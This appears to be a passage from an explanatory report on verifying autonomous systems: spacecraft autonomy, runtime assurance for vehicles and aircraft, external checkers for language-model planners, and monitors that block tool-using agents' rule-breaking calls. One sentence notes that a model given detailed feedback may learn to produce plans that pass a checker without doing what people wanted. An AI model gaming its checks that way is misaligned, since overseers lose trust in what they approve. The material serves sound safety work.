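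In the same run, supporting software unexpectedly failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's state was then wrong. The error was harmless, and the experiment went on to meet all its objectives. Those objectives required Remote Agent to demonstrate each function, which is a much lower standard than showing that it would work reliably.

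### Layered checks on Earth Observing One

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment put more of the checking on board. Its software controlled Earth Observing One, a satellite that could detect events such as eruptions and floods in its images and then schedule further observations. Chien, Cichy and colleagues, in *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, described the design shortly before the flight. It had three layers, each of which checked the output of the one above:

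1. The planner scheduled activities over tens of minutes while respecting the satellite's limits.
2. The executive tested the conditions for each activity just before running it and monitored the satellite's state every few seconds.
3. The flight software rejected dangerous commands from any source and could put the satellite into a safe state.

Engineers generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model, so these checks applied the planner's rules to newer data. For example, the data recorder could hold at most 63 files. The planner reserved space for new files when it scheduled a recording, and the executive counted the files again just before the recording began. If the planner expected 50 files on the recorder but there were actually 60, the executive would block a recording that needed five more.

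Errors in the rule also pass into the generated check. For example, the paper's text says the instrument cover must be open for calibration, but both the planner's model and the generated check require it to be closed. Whichever is right, comparing the model with the check would not reveal an error, because the generator copied the condition from the model.

To test the model itself, the team used it to plan observations that the satellite had already made, then compared the resulting commands with those that human operators had sent. If two commands came in a different order, for instance, the model might be missing a constraint. The team also compared predicted telemetry with actual telemetry. Both comparisons used evidence from outside the model, which a generated check can't supply.

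Specialists in each part of the satellite also listed possible hazards, and the team added safeguards at as many levels as it reasonably could. Chien reports that they studied over 80 hazards. The table gives the safeguards for two of them.

| Level | Instruments overheat because they stay on too long | Instruments face the Sun with their covers open |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Confirm that an "off" command follows each "on" command soon enough | Confirm the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
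| Planner | Schedule "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Schedule manoeuvres only when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switch off an instrument that has been on too long | Block manoeuvres while the covers are open |

The flight software also aborted any manoeuvre that pointed the instruments at the Sun. But the team didn't want to rely on this safeguard, because nobody could be sure that it covered every hazard.

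Testing alone could not have covered every situation, because the satellite's state and goals involved 38 parameters, which give about 275 billion combinations even with only two values each. The team therefore planned to introduce the software in stages. At first, the satellite would send the executive's commands to the ground for review instead of carrying them out. Later, the planner and executive would both run on board with their commands still blocked, and they would take control only after that stage.

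The experiment was meant to last six months, but Chien, who led the work, reports that the software remained the satellite's main operations system until 2017. He considers the layered design very effective and attributes most of the anomalies to systems engineering, not basic coding errors. More than a dozen years of use is substantial evidence that the system as a whole worked. It is weaker evidence for the checks, because Chien doesn't say how many commands each layer blocked. If the planner rarely made mistakes, the checks may have blocked few commands.

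Livingstone 2, a later version of the diagnosis program, also flew on this satellite as a further experiment. The mission did not use it operationally.

### Recovery plans for Europa Clipper

A probe whose computer resets during an important observation may not have time to wait for help from Earth. Europa Clipper, a NASA mission to Jupiter's moon Europa, passes through intense radiation on each flyby that can cause such a reset. A flyby lasts about four hours, and a signal takes about an hour and a half to reach Earth and return.

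*Validation of Fault-Tolerant Plans for Europa Clipper*, by Schaffer, Chien and Ferguson, describes a recovery method that the mission was evaluating in 2018. Operators would send a normal plan and a table listing, for each moment of the flyby, the state each instrument should return to after a reset. The spacecraft would restore those states and then resume the plan.

A valid plan and a sensible-looking table can still fail in combination if the computer resets at the wrong moment. Suppose the plan switches an instrument from a high data rate to a low one at 12:00:00. After a reset, the computer reads the table at 11:59:58, finds "high rate" and takes five seconds to restore that setting. It does not run the plan's commands during those five seconds, so it misses the switch and the instrument stays at the high rate.

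Schaffer and colleagues built a prototype that searches for such moments:

1. Insert a fault into the plan, including the reset, the restoration of the instruments and the return to the plan.
2. Predict everything that follows and look for broken rules, even long after the fault.
3. Repeat this for faults at other times. If two neighbouring times give different results, test the times between them until the boundary is clear.
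4. Report every interval in which a fault would eventually break a rule.

In a scenario with a magnetometer, the prototype found two such intervals. In one, the instrument could miss a switch, as in the example above. In the other, it would keep recording at the high rate during the recovery and overflow its memory. The researchers solved both problems by moving the change to the low rate slightly earlier in the recovery table.

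They had made the same kind of adjustment for a radar instrument, but a recovery near the end of the flyby could then switch the radar off while it was still running its own sequence of operations. They had to undo the adjustment for that transition.

This search extends the requirement that a repair should work under every remaining diagnosis by requiring the recovery to work at every time the fault could occur. But the prototype doesn't fully guarantee this. If a fault gives the same result at two neighbouring times, the search treats all the times between them as the same, so it could miss a short dangerous interval. The tests used only part of the spacecraft model and exaggerated some limits to provoke conflicts, so they provide little evidence of how often real flyby plans would contain such errors. The prototype considered only one fault per flyby, because the mission's policy was to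 enter safe mode after a second.

### Perseverance's routes in December 2025

In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to plan routes for the Perseverance rover on Mars. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres along these routes on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude analysed orbital images and data on the slope of the ground, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced a series of waypoints, the places where the rover takes up new instructions.

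Before sending the routes, JPL's engineers checked them on Earth by running the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verifying over 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the rover team uses this simulation every day, and that it also predicted the rover's position and any hazards along the route.

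The two accounts differ on how much people contributed. According to JPL's summary, the AI created the route without input from human route planners. Anthropic says JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. The rover's drivers divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, which showed more clearly in images taken from the ground. Claude had not received those images. The accounts are compatible if JPL's summary refers only to the original route.

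The correction shows why a human review with different data can be useful even after a detailed simulation. A simulation can't reveal a ripple that is missing from its terrain data. The rover's own navigation software, which can steer around obstacles between waypoints, provided further protection.

Neither account gives the number of waypoints that the simulation or the drivers rejected. The two successful drives are also weak evidence of reliability, because a planner whose routes failed half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of producing two good ones in a row.

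### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

A rover can wait for engineers to simulate its next drive, but an aircraft or car controller may issue many commands every second. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains runtime assurance, which engineers can use to protect such a system. The primary controller can be a neural network, a complicated program or a person, and engineers don't need to prove it safe. A monitor watches the system's state and the proposed commands, and a simpler backup controller takes over when necessary.

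In the Simplex design, the monitor switches control from the primary controller to the backup. Some other designs change the proposed command only as much as safety requires. Either way, the primary controller may act only while the backup can still keep the system safe.

It is not enough to test whether the system is safe at this moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it has not broken any rule yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, *C*_A, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from a smaller safe set, *C*_S. Under a suitable controller, a system that starts in the safe set stays there:

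if *x*(*t*₀) ∈ *C*_S, then *x*(*t*) ∈ *C*_S for all *t* ≥ *t*₀.

A braking example shows how to test for this. A car is travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 6 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres.

A plan to continue at 20 m/s therefore needs at least 43.3 metres of clear road at every moment.

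The monitor also has to allow for the time until its next check. Suppose it runs every 0.1 seconds and there are now 45 metres of clear road. The car could still stop with 1.7 metres to spare. But if it continues at the same speed until the next check, it will travel 2 metres and have only 43 left, which is too short to stop in, so the monitor has to start braking now.

This check uses only the speed, the clear distance and two constants, so engineers can replace the primary controller without verifying the monitor and the backup again. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a major advantage for systems that use machine learning, although they still recommend having some confidence in the primary controller.

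The guarantee depends on the constants. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres to stop. A car that relied on the dry-road figure and triggered the brakes 43.3 metres from an obstacle would hit it at about 11.5 m/s, or 42 km/h. Always assuming a wet road would avoid this, but the car would brake unnecessarily on dry roads. The measured distance can be wrong, so the guarantee also depends on the car's perception.

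Runtime assurance needs a fallback that is safe from the current state. A car or an aircraft on the ground can usually stop. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, presents a monitor for a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. One of the monitor's rules raises an alarm if the aircraft's heading is off by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds. The system can then switch to simpler steering, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

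The researchers tested the system in a flight simulator, and the results depended strongly on how far they allowed the aircraft to stray from the centre line. Almost no runs passed with a limit of 30 feet, and about half passed with a limit of 40 feet. A large enough limit would let every run pass, but the aircraft could then leave the runway. The limit therefore determines both how often the monitor intervenes and how much protection it gives.

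### Automatic recovery from a dive

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter from the pilot, who is the primary controller, when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016, less than two years after Auto GCAS entered service. A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned him, and his instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times by radio to recover. He did not respond. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

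There is strong evidence that the automatic intervention prevented an accident, which is often difficult to show. The pilot was unconscious and the warnings had failed. At the dive's average rate, the aircraft would have lost 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds. The trigger and the manoeuvre both worked when they were needed, but one recovery can't show how often the system would succeed.

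The timing of the trigger is also a compromise. Fighter pilots sometimes fly low or dive on purpose, so a system that took over early would interfere with normal flying. If it waited too long, the manoeuvre could no longer save the aircraft.

### Checking a car's trajectory while it drives

The space a car needs also depends on what other drivers may do. Suppose the car from the braking example is following another car at the same speed, and the car in front can slow by at most 8 m/s every second. The car in front then needs at least 25 metres to stop and the car behind needs 43.3 metres, so a gap of 18.3 metres is enough. If the car in front could stop instantly, for example by hitting something, the gap would have to be 43.3 metres.

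Christian Pek and colleagues developed a more general check of this kind in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020). It works alongside an ordinary planner for self-driving cars:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The verifier calculates where other road users could go without breaking the traffic rules.
3. The verifier tests whether the next part of the trajectory avoids all of those places, and whether a fallback trajectory can then bring the car to a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place.
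4. If both tests succeed, the car follows the next part of the trajectory. Otherwise it follows the fallback from the last successful check.

The car starts a new part of a trajectory only if it has a verified fallback for the end of that part. So if it begins with a safe fallback, it always has one, provided that the model is right and other road users obey the rules. The method aims to ensure that the car doesn't cause an accident, but it can't prevent every accident that others cause.

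Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car followed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users. This is a good test of whether the verifier can compensate for a poor planner, but it is less informative about how other drivers would respond to the car, because road users in a recording can't react to it.

### Counting missed hazards and needless interventions

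Reports from real use often give the number of accidents a safety system has prevented, but that number alone doesn't show how good the system is. The table compares two hypothetical monitors that have operated for the same number of hours.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | 10 | 10 |
| Hazards missed | 0 | 40 |
| Needless interventions | 5 | 2,000 |

Monitor A responded to every hazard, and two thirds of its interventions were necessary. Monitor B responded to only a fifth of the hazards, and about one in 200 of its interventions was necessary. Each prevented ten accidents, so reporting only that number would make them look equal.

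Missed hazards are fairly easy to count when they cause accidents, but near misses may show up only in a careful search of the logs. Needless interventions are harder to identify, because an intervention changes what happens next. If a car brakes and nothing goes wrong, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Investigators can simulate what would have happened without the intervention, but the result depends on the simulation.

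Running the monitor for a while without giving it control can reduce this problem, much as the Sciencecraft team planned to do with its planner and executive. The monitor records when it would have intervened. If the vehicle then continues safely, the intervention would probably have been unnecessary. This is reasonable only while a trusted operator is in control.

Even complete counts give limited evidence about very rare failures. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation requires the most serious failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Sciencecraft ran its satellite for roughly thirteen years, which is about 114,000 hours of continuous operation. Even a perfect record over that time would show only that failures occur less than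 about once in 38,000 hours, at the same confidence.

Operating experience is more useful for testing the assumptions behind a proof. If a proof assumes that a car can always brake at 6 m/s² or more, a few hundred measured stops can show that it often brakes less hard, long before the error causes a crash. A single failure can also reveal a fault nobody thought to look for, as the deadlock on Deep Space 1 did after thousands of successful runs on the ground.

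## Experiments with language models that plan under an external checker

In an experiment, researchers can count the wrong plans a checker accepts. They choose problems whose answers a trusted program can verify, have a language model produce plans, and compare the checker's decisions with the correct ones. A flight record can show this number only if someone examined every plan again afterwards.

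### Generate, check, report and retry

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models can't plan by themselves but are a useful source of candidate plans. Their LLM-Modulo design works as follows:

1. The language model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Several checkers, which they call critics, test the plan. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether every precondition holds or a trip stays within its budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences.
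3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can output it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' reports into one message and sends it to the language model, which proposes another plan. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds.

VAL can serve as the hard critic for classical plans. It might report only that the plan is wrong, or it might report the first error or all of the errors. In the valve example, a useful report on the plan "fire" would be that firing requires fuel at the engine.

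If the hard critics are sound, every plan the system outputs satisfies the specification. The system outputs a plan only if the language model proposes a valid one before the rounds run out.

The language model may also do other tasks in this design, such as drafting the domain model or rewriting a plan in the format a critic needs. Mistakes in these tasks can weaken the guarantee, so Kambhampati and colleagues want an expert to review each domain model once. They keep people out of the retry loop, partly because someone who knows the answer may unknowingly steer the language model towards it.

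They also acknowledge that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude cheaper to run on problems it can handle. LLM-Modulo is meant for problems whose requirements no single planner covers, since adding another critic is easier than extending a planner.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on four scheduling tasks. The table shows the share of problems solved with a single answer and with up to ten rounds.

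| Task | Problems | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, ten rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 180 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip Planning | 1,600 | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting Planning | 1,000 | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar Scheduling | 1,000 | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Every score rose, but about three quarters of the Travel Planner requests still ended without a correct plan. On the 200 hardest Trip Planning problems, which involve ten cities, GPT-4o went from no correct answers to six. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero, since a critic can't raise the score if the model never generates a correct plan.

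The experiment provides little evidence about false acceptances, because the critics came from the benchmarks' own code, so a plan that passed them was likely to count as correct. Meeting Planning may be an exception. Its goal is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic that Gundawar and colleagues describe tests only whether each meeting is feasible. It could accept a plan to meet one friend when five were available.

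### Self-criticism compared with an external checker

Writing critics takes work, so a tempting shortcut is to have the language model check its own plans. Many researchers expected this to help because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested the idea with GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds:

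- In Game of 24, the task is to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour.
- In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with obscured names for the actions and facts.

In one version of the loop, GPT-4 judged and criticised its own answers. In another, a sound program judged each answer and told GPT-4 about the first error. In a third, the program gave no feedback, and GPT-4 received the original question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer or 15 attempts had failed.

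| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker, reports first error | Sound checker, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four problems, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans.

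Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of an external checker comes from many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a correct one, and that the content of the feedback matters much less. The results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld fit this conclusion well. In ordinary Blocksworld, though, the language model solved 19 more of the 100 problems when the checker reported the first error than when the question was repeated. Feedback probably helps when the model can interpret the problem well enough to use it.

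### How well newer models plan

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and planning ability has improved greatly since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks and needed plans of over 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026, solved 245.

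The table compares the two strongest models from OpenAI and Google in the study with Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won one of the competition's tracks. Each domain has 45 problems. In the last column, random strings replace all the meaningful names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
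| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date, at least for classical problems where any valid plan is acceptable. Memory of similar problems may explain part of the result. In its reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the domains from their structure, even without the names. But it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and it solved only seven fewer problems across those four domains when the names were replaced.

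A checker is useful even when language models plan well. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 problems unsolved, and nothing in its design guarantees that a plan it outputs is valid. A validator also makes it easy to combine generators. An operator who ran both Scorpion Maidu and Gemini, and kept only plans that passed VAL, would have solved at least 279 of the 360 problems, because the two are strong in different domains. However, the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors, whereas the classical planners ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds.

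### How well newer models check plans

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, compared two ways of using a language model to check plans written in ordinary language. The first was to ask the model directly whether a plan was valid. In the second, the model translated the plan and its goal into a formal description, which a separate program called NuSMV then checked.

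The translation represents each fact as a true-or-false variable. Another variable records the current stage of the plan, so that the actions take place in order. Each action changes the facts only if its preconditions hold. The goal becomes a formula stating that the desired facts eventually hold. NuSMV, a model checker, then searches for a run of this small system that violates the formula.

With GPT-5 as the translator, 99.4% of the plans that the second method's checker accepted were valid (precision), and the checker accepted 93.3% of the valid plans (recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.3%.

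These figures leave out the 6.9% of cases where the translation was malformed and NuSMV could not return a result. If those cases count as rejections, the method accepts only about 87% of valid plans.

GPT-5 did better when asked directly than when it translated the plan for NuSMV to check. Its precision, recall and F1 were all 99.65% when asked directly, it always gave an answer, and it took about 15 seconds per plan instead of 47. GPT-4o also did better this way, with an F1 of 80% compared with 51%. NuSMV is reliable, but it can check only the translation, and Ramani and colleagues found cases where GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully matching the original plan.

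The direct result is much better than GPT-4's self-checking, but the conditions were easier. The plans came from PlanBench, an older benchmark whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps, according to Corrêa and colleagues. GPT-5 also didn't write the plans it was checking. A model may be worse at spotting its own mistakes, because the misunderstanding that produced a wrong plan can also make the plan look right. For classical plans there is little reason to take this risk, since a validator is sound and needs much less computation. A language model is more useful as a checker when nobody has written a domain model.

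### When the checker tests a different plan or problem

Even a sound validator can test the wrong thing if another program changes its input first. This can happen in LexiCon, a planning benchmark presented in *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). It adds constraints to existing planning problems, describes them in ordinary language, and validates the plans that language models return. If an action doesn't match the required format, the system replaces it with the closest action in the domain, measured by edit distance (the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or changed). The replacement may not be executable at that point, so the validator still has to test it.

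Suppose a language model proposes "open valve C, fire" for a system with only valves A and B. Both names are one letter away from C. If the matching step picks B, the validator receives "open valve B, fire" and correctly accepts it, although the language model never wrote that plan. In a benchmark, the correction only inflates the scores a little. In a real system, the controller must carry out exactly the plan that the validator accepted. If it uses the original text instead, it will send an unchecked command. Rejecting the malformed plan is simpler and requires only another attempt.

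LexiCon also shows why the validator needs all the constraints. In one problem, the agent has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions without constraints. The shortest plan takes 14 actions when a green door must stay locked, the agent must visit a certain room, and a purple box must later be in another room. OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it, which a validator that checks preconditions would catch. DeepSeek R1 ignored the requirement to move the box, so a validator that tested only preconditions and the goal might have accepted its plan.

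More constraints also make the generator less accurate. On LexiCon's Blocksworld problems, o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of those with one constraint, 30% with three, 10% with seven and none with ten. Some of the other answers were valid but longer than necessary. Even so, most models produced no valid plan for most problems with ten constraints.

In *SokoBench* (2026), Monti, Nicolini and colleagues tested whether external planning tools could make up for language models' weak planning. They used simplified versions of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each map is a single straight corridor with one box, so the only difficulty is repeating the same move the right number of times. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B became much less accurate when the solution required more than about 25 moves.

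Monti and colleagues attribute this mainly to accumulated counting errors. If a model has a 2% chance of losing count at each square, it gets through 25 squares without an error 60% of the time, but 100 squares only 13% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to planning in general, since GPT-5 and Gemini found valid plans hundreds of steps long in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. Those problems were written in a formal language that names each object, while a SokoBench corridor is a long row of nearly identical symbols.

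The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini a correct, human-written domain model and access to a classical planner, so the model only had to describe the particular map in the formal language. This improved the results modestly. In 320 runs, GPT-5-mini wrote a file with a syntax error only seven times. Most failures came from well-formed files that described the wrong map, often with a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner found plans that were correct for the described map but not for the real one.

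A validator that used the same file would have accepted that plan too. To catch the error, a checker would have to run the moves on the original map. Better still, a short conventional program, rather than the language model, could read the map and write the problem file.

### Learned checkers

A validator needs a domain model, which may not exist for requests such as "find a picture of a beach and turn it into a video". One alternative is to train a checker on examples. In *GNNVerifier*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for plans that call a series of software tools. The checker represents each plan as a graph whose nodes are tool calls and whose arrows show their order and dependencies. A graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, scores the whole plan from 0 to 1 and estimates the risk of an error at each node and arrow.

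Training the network requires wrong plans with labelled errors, which are scarce, so Hao and colleagues made them by damaging correct plans. They swapped a tool for a similar one, deleted intermediate steps, or merged several steps into one. They kept the inputs and outputs of neighbouring tools compatible so that the network couldn't detect the damage from mismatched file types alone.

When a plan's GNNVerifier score is too low, a language model may change the risky parts by replacing a tool or inserting a step. The system keeps the new plan only if it scores higher than the original. Otherwise it returns the original, even though that plan failed the check, so GNNVerifier mainly revises plans rather than blocking them.

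With GPT-4o as the planner, one round of correction raised the share of plans that exactly matched the reference answer from 34.2% to 43.8% on a set of machine-learning tasks, and from 72.8% to 78.8% on a set of everyday services. When GPT-4o revised its own plans without the network, the shares fell to 31.2% and 48.2%. The share of plans that work is probably higher in every case, because a plan can differ from the reference and still work.

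A learned checker can also reduce accuracy. Hao and colleagues tested a version that judged each step without combining information from neighbouring steps, and it lowered a stronger planner's accuracy on the machine-learning tasks from 41.2% to 33.0%. Even the full network is not guaranteed to be sound, and it learned from artificial errors that may differ from those a new language model makes. Before relying on it to approve plans, an operator would need to know how often it accepts wrong ones.

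### How many accepted plans are wrong

A checker's error rates don't directly give the share of accepted plans that are wrong. That share also depends on the generator. Let *a* be the share of the generator's plans that are correct, *c* the share of correct plans that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong plans that it accepts. The share of accepted plans that are wrong is

(1 − *a*)*f* ÷ (*ac* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

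Suppose a checker accepts every correct plan and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 plans, a planner that is right 60% of the time produces 6,000 correct plans and 4,000 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 6,000 correct plans and 200 wrong ones, so 3.2% of the accepted plans are wrong. If the planner is right only 5% of the time, the checker accepts 500 correct plans and 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so 48.7% of the accepted plans are wrong.

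The table applies the formula to the error rates GPT-4 had as a checker in the experiments by Stechly and colleagues, on the assumption that these rates also hold for GPT-4's first answers.

| Problem | Correct answers from generator | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 79.3% | 10.4% | 71% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 89% |
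| Blocksworld | 40% | 84.5% | 18.6% | 25% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 81% |

The checker accepts a larger share of wrong answers on Blocksworld than on any other task, yet the answers it accepts there are the most likely to be correct. On Mystery Blocksworld it accepts only one wrong plan in 200, but it also rejects nearly all the correct ones, so about four in five accepted plans are wrong. The four-in-five estimate is very uncertain because the test included only two false acceptances and three correct ones.

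GPT-5's results on PlanBench imply that it accepted roughly 0.5% of wrong plans when asked directly. At that rate, about 0.3% of accepted plans would be wrong for the planner that is right 60% of the time, and about 8% for the planner that is right 5% of the time. A sound checker accepts no wrong plans, so the share would be zero for both.

### What retries change

Retrying after a rejection produces more accepted plans, but it doesn't make them more reliable. Suppose that the attempts are independent. On each attempt, the checker accepts a correct plan with probability *p* = *ac* and a wrong one with probability *w* = (1 − *a*)*f*, and otherwise rejects the plan, with probability *r* = 1 − *p* − *w*. Over *n* attempts, the probability of ending with a correct plan is

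*p*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

The probability of ending with a wrong plan is *w* times the same sum. Dividing this by the probability of ending with any accepted plan cancels the sum, so the share of accepted plans that are wrong stays at *w* ÷ (*p* + *w*), regardless of the number of attempts.

Allowing more attempts still increases the number of wrong plans that someone might carry out. With the 5% planner, a single attempt ends in an accepted wrong plan for 4.75% of tasks and in a correct plan for 5%. With up to 15 attempts, both shares rise about eightfold, to about 38% and 40% respectively.

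GPT-4 solved 40% of Blocksworld problems in a single attempt. With a sound checker, Stechly and colleagues measured a success rate of 68% with 15 attempts and 72% with 25. If the attempts had been independent, 15 would have raised the rate to over 99.9%. The gain was smaller because GPT-4 solved some problems easily and almost never solved others.

With an imperfect checker, this unevenness makes retries more dangerous. In an extreme case, a planner always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong plans. After one attempt, 3.2% of accepted plans are wrong, as before. The planner then retries only the tasks it can't solve. After 15 attempts, the checker has accepted a wrong plan for more than half of those tasks, and 26% of all accepted plans are wrong.

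This calculation assumes that each wrong plan is a new chance for the checker to make a mistake. If the language model keeps proposing the same wrong plan, a deterministic checker that rejected it once will reject it every time, so the retries add no risk. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest varying the prompt to get different candidates. This raises the chance of finding a correct plan, but it also produces a wider range of wrong plans, any of which the checker might wrongly accept. Detailed feedback can also increase this risk, since the model may learn to produce plans that pass the checker but don't do what the people who wrote the specification wanted.

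**Checkers can share mistakes.** A second checker helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Two such checkers that each accept 5% of wrong plans would together accept only 0.25%. For the planner whose plans are correct 5% of the time, the share of accepted plans that are wrong would fall from 48.7% to 4.5%. If both checkers miss exactly the same wrong plans, the second adds nothing. Checkers that share a domain model, or language models with similar training, probably fall somewhere in between.

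In 2024, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied repeated attempts with imperfect checkers, using programming problems whose tests caught only some errors. They found that programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when a weaker model had written them, as the formula predicts. They also argued that no number of retries can remove this error, and that if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the best number of attempts can be fewer than ten.

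An operator should set the retry limit according to how much harm a false acceptance would do, and use the fallback once the limit is reached. It also makes sense to measure the checker's error rates separately for first attempts and for plans that follow several rejections, because those plans come mostly from the tasks that are hardest for the generator.

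## Experiments on checking the actions of tool-using agents

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, for instance to look up a booking or issue a refund. It usually chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one. A planner can try again if its plan fails a check, but an agent that a checker stops halfway through a task may already have changed a customer's records. Experiments on such agents therefore measure both how often the agent breaks a rule and how many tasks it still completes.

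### Three ways to enforce one rule

In one set of tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. The airline's policy lets the agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. The cancellation tool will cancel any reservation, whether or not the agent has checked.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123. The agent intends to look it up, confirm that the booking is less than a day old, and cancel it. It has left out the flown check. A checker can catch this in three ways:

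- It can verify the whole plan first, as *Soteria* does. The agent writes its plan in a formal language, and the verifier rejects the plan because one path leads to the cancellation without a flown check. At that point the agent has not called any tools.
- It can check each call just before it runs. The agent looks up the reservation, which breaks no rule, and then tries to cancel it. A monitor finds no flown check in the record of earlier calls and blocks the cancellation. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing rules that a monitor can enforce in this way.
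- It can steer the agent towards permitted calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a system called Agent-C that does this. When the language model writes a call to the cancellation tool, Agent-C discards it and has the model write another, until the model produces a permitted call such as the flown check.

### Steps that must come later

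Suppose the airline also requires a confirmation email after every cancellation. When the agent proposes to cancel, there is no reason for a monitor to block the call, because the agent can still send the email later. The same is true of every later call. The violation becomes certain only when the agent stops, and by then there is no call left to block and the monitor can't make the agent send the email.

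A monitor could catch the omission by refusing to let the agent finish, but this wouldn't help if the email tool had failed or the agent had run out of turns. In Agent-C, the session ends in an error state if the agent tries to stop while a required call may still be outstanding.

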